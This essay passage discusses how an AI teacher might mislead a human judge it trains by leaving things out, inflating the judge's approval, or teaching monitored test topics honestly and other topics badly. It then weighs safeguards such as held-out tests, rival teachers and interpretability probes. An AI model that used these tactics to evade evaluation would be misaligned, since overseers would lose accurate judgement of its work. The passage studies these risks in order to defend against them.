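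The judge can't tell whether lessons have made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones or only more willing to approve. Suppose that half of a system's answers are right. Before the lessons, the judge approves 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and afterward 90% and 80%. Its overall approval rate has risen from 60% to 85%, and it probably feels much more competent. But the gap between its approval rates for right and wrong answers, which measures how well it separates them, has fallen from 20 points to 10. A developer who rewards the teacher for approval would be rewarding lessons that made the judge less discerning.

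The teacher can mislead the judge without saying anything false. The system that wrote the report on electric buses could teach the official to check sources, redo sums and test whether a conclusion follows, and the official would get better at all of these useful skills. But if the lessons never mention looking for missing costs, the official will approve the report that leaves out the chargers, and with more confidence than before.

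The objection doesn't show that a judge should refuse to learn from an AI system. Human students also get their standards from their teachers, and some later use other sources of evidence to prove those teachers wrong. The judge needs such sources too.

One safeguard is to test the judge on questions whose answers the teacher didn't supply. In the example above, a set of questions with known answers would reveal that the gap had shrunk. Developers could also reward the teacher for the judge's accuracy on such questions instead of for its approval, although a critic rewarded in roughly this way in Google DeepMind's debate experiment improved only slowly. But developers lack known answers to the questions where the judge most needs help, and a system that recognised the test topics could teach those honestly and other topics badly. An outside test is still worth having. In Endo's study, all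 the models improved by Kohlberg's scoring, and only the deception test revealed that some behaved no better.

Using several systems as teachers helps with omissions. One system could give the judge the lesson and another could list what the lesson left out, which is easier than finding a flaw in a long proof. But this works only if the systems don't share blind spots, and language models often do.

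Testing judges on new cases is a good way to find out whether they have only memorised the lesson, but it is less likely to reveal that the lesson is false, because someone can apply a bad rule consistently to new cases. An astrologer's pupil, for example, can learn to read unfamiliar charts exactly as the astrologer would. The grandmasters' test had this weakness because AlphaZero supplied the answers to the new puzzles too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams' extensions avoided it because each came with a proof that other people could check.

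Kim and colleagues suggest another check, which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. Researchers would question a model while altering parts of its internal activity, and check whether its explanations match the effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control. This could catch a teacher that misreports its reasoning, but not one that accurately reports mistaken reasoning.

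All of these checks are weakest on moral questions, which have no accepted answers to check against. In the moral-graph study, a language model conducted the interviews, and its questions may have influenced which values people expressed. A judge could take lessons from systems trained in rival moral traditions and discuss them with people whom none of those systems had taught. That would at least expose lessons that convince only the people who were taught them. If the two groups still disagreed after these discussions, there would be no result, such as a won game or a finished proof, to show who was right.
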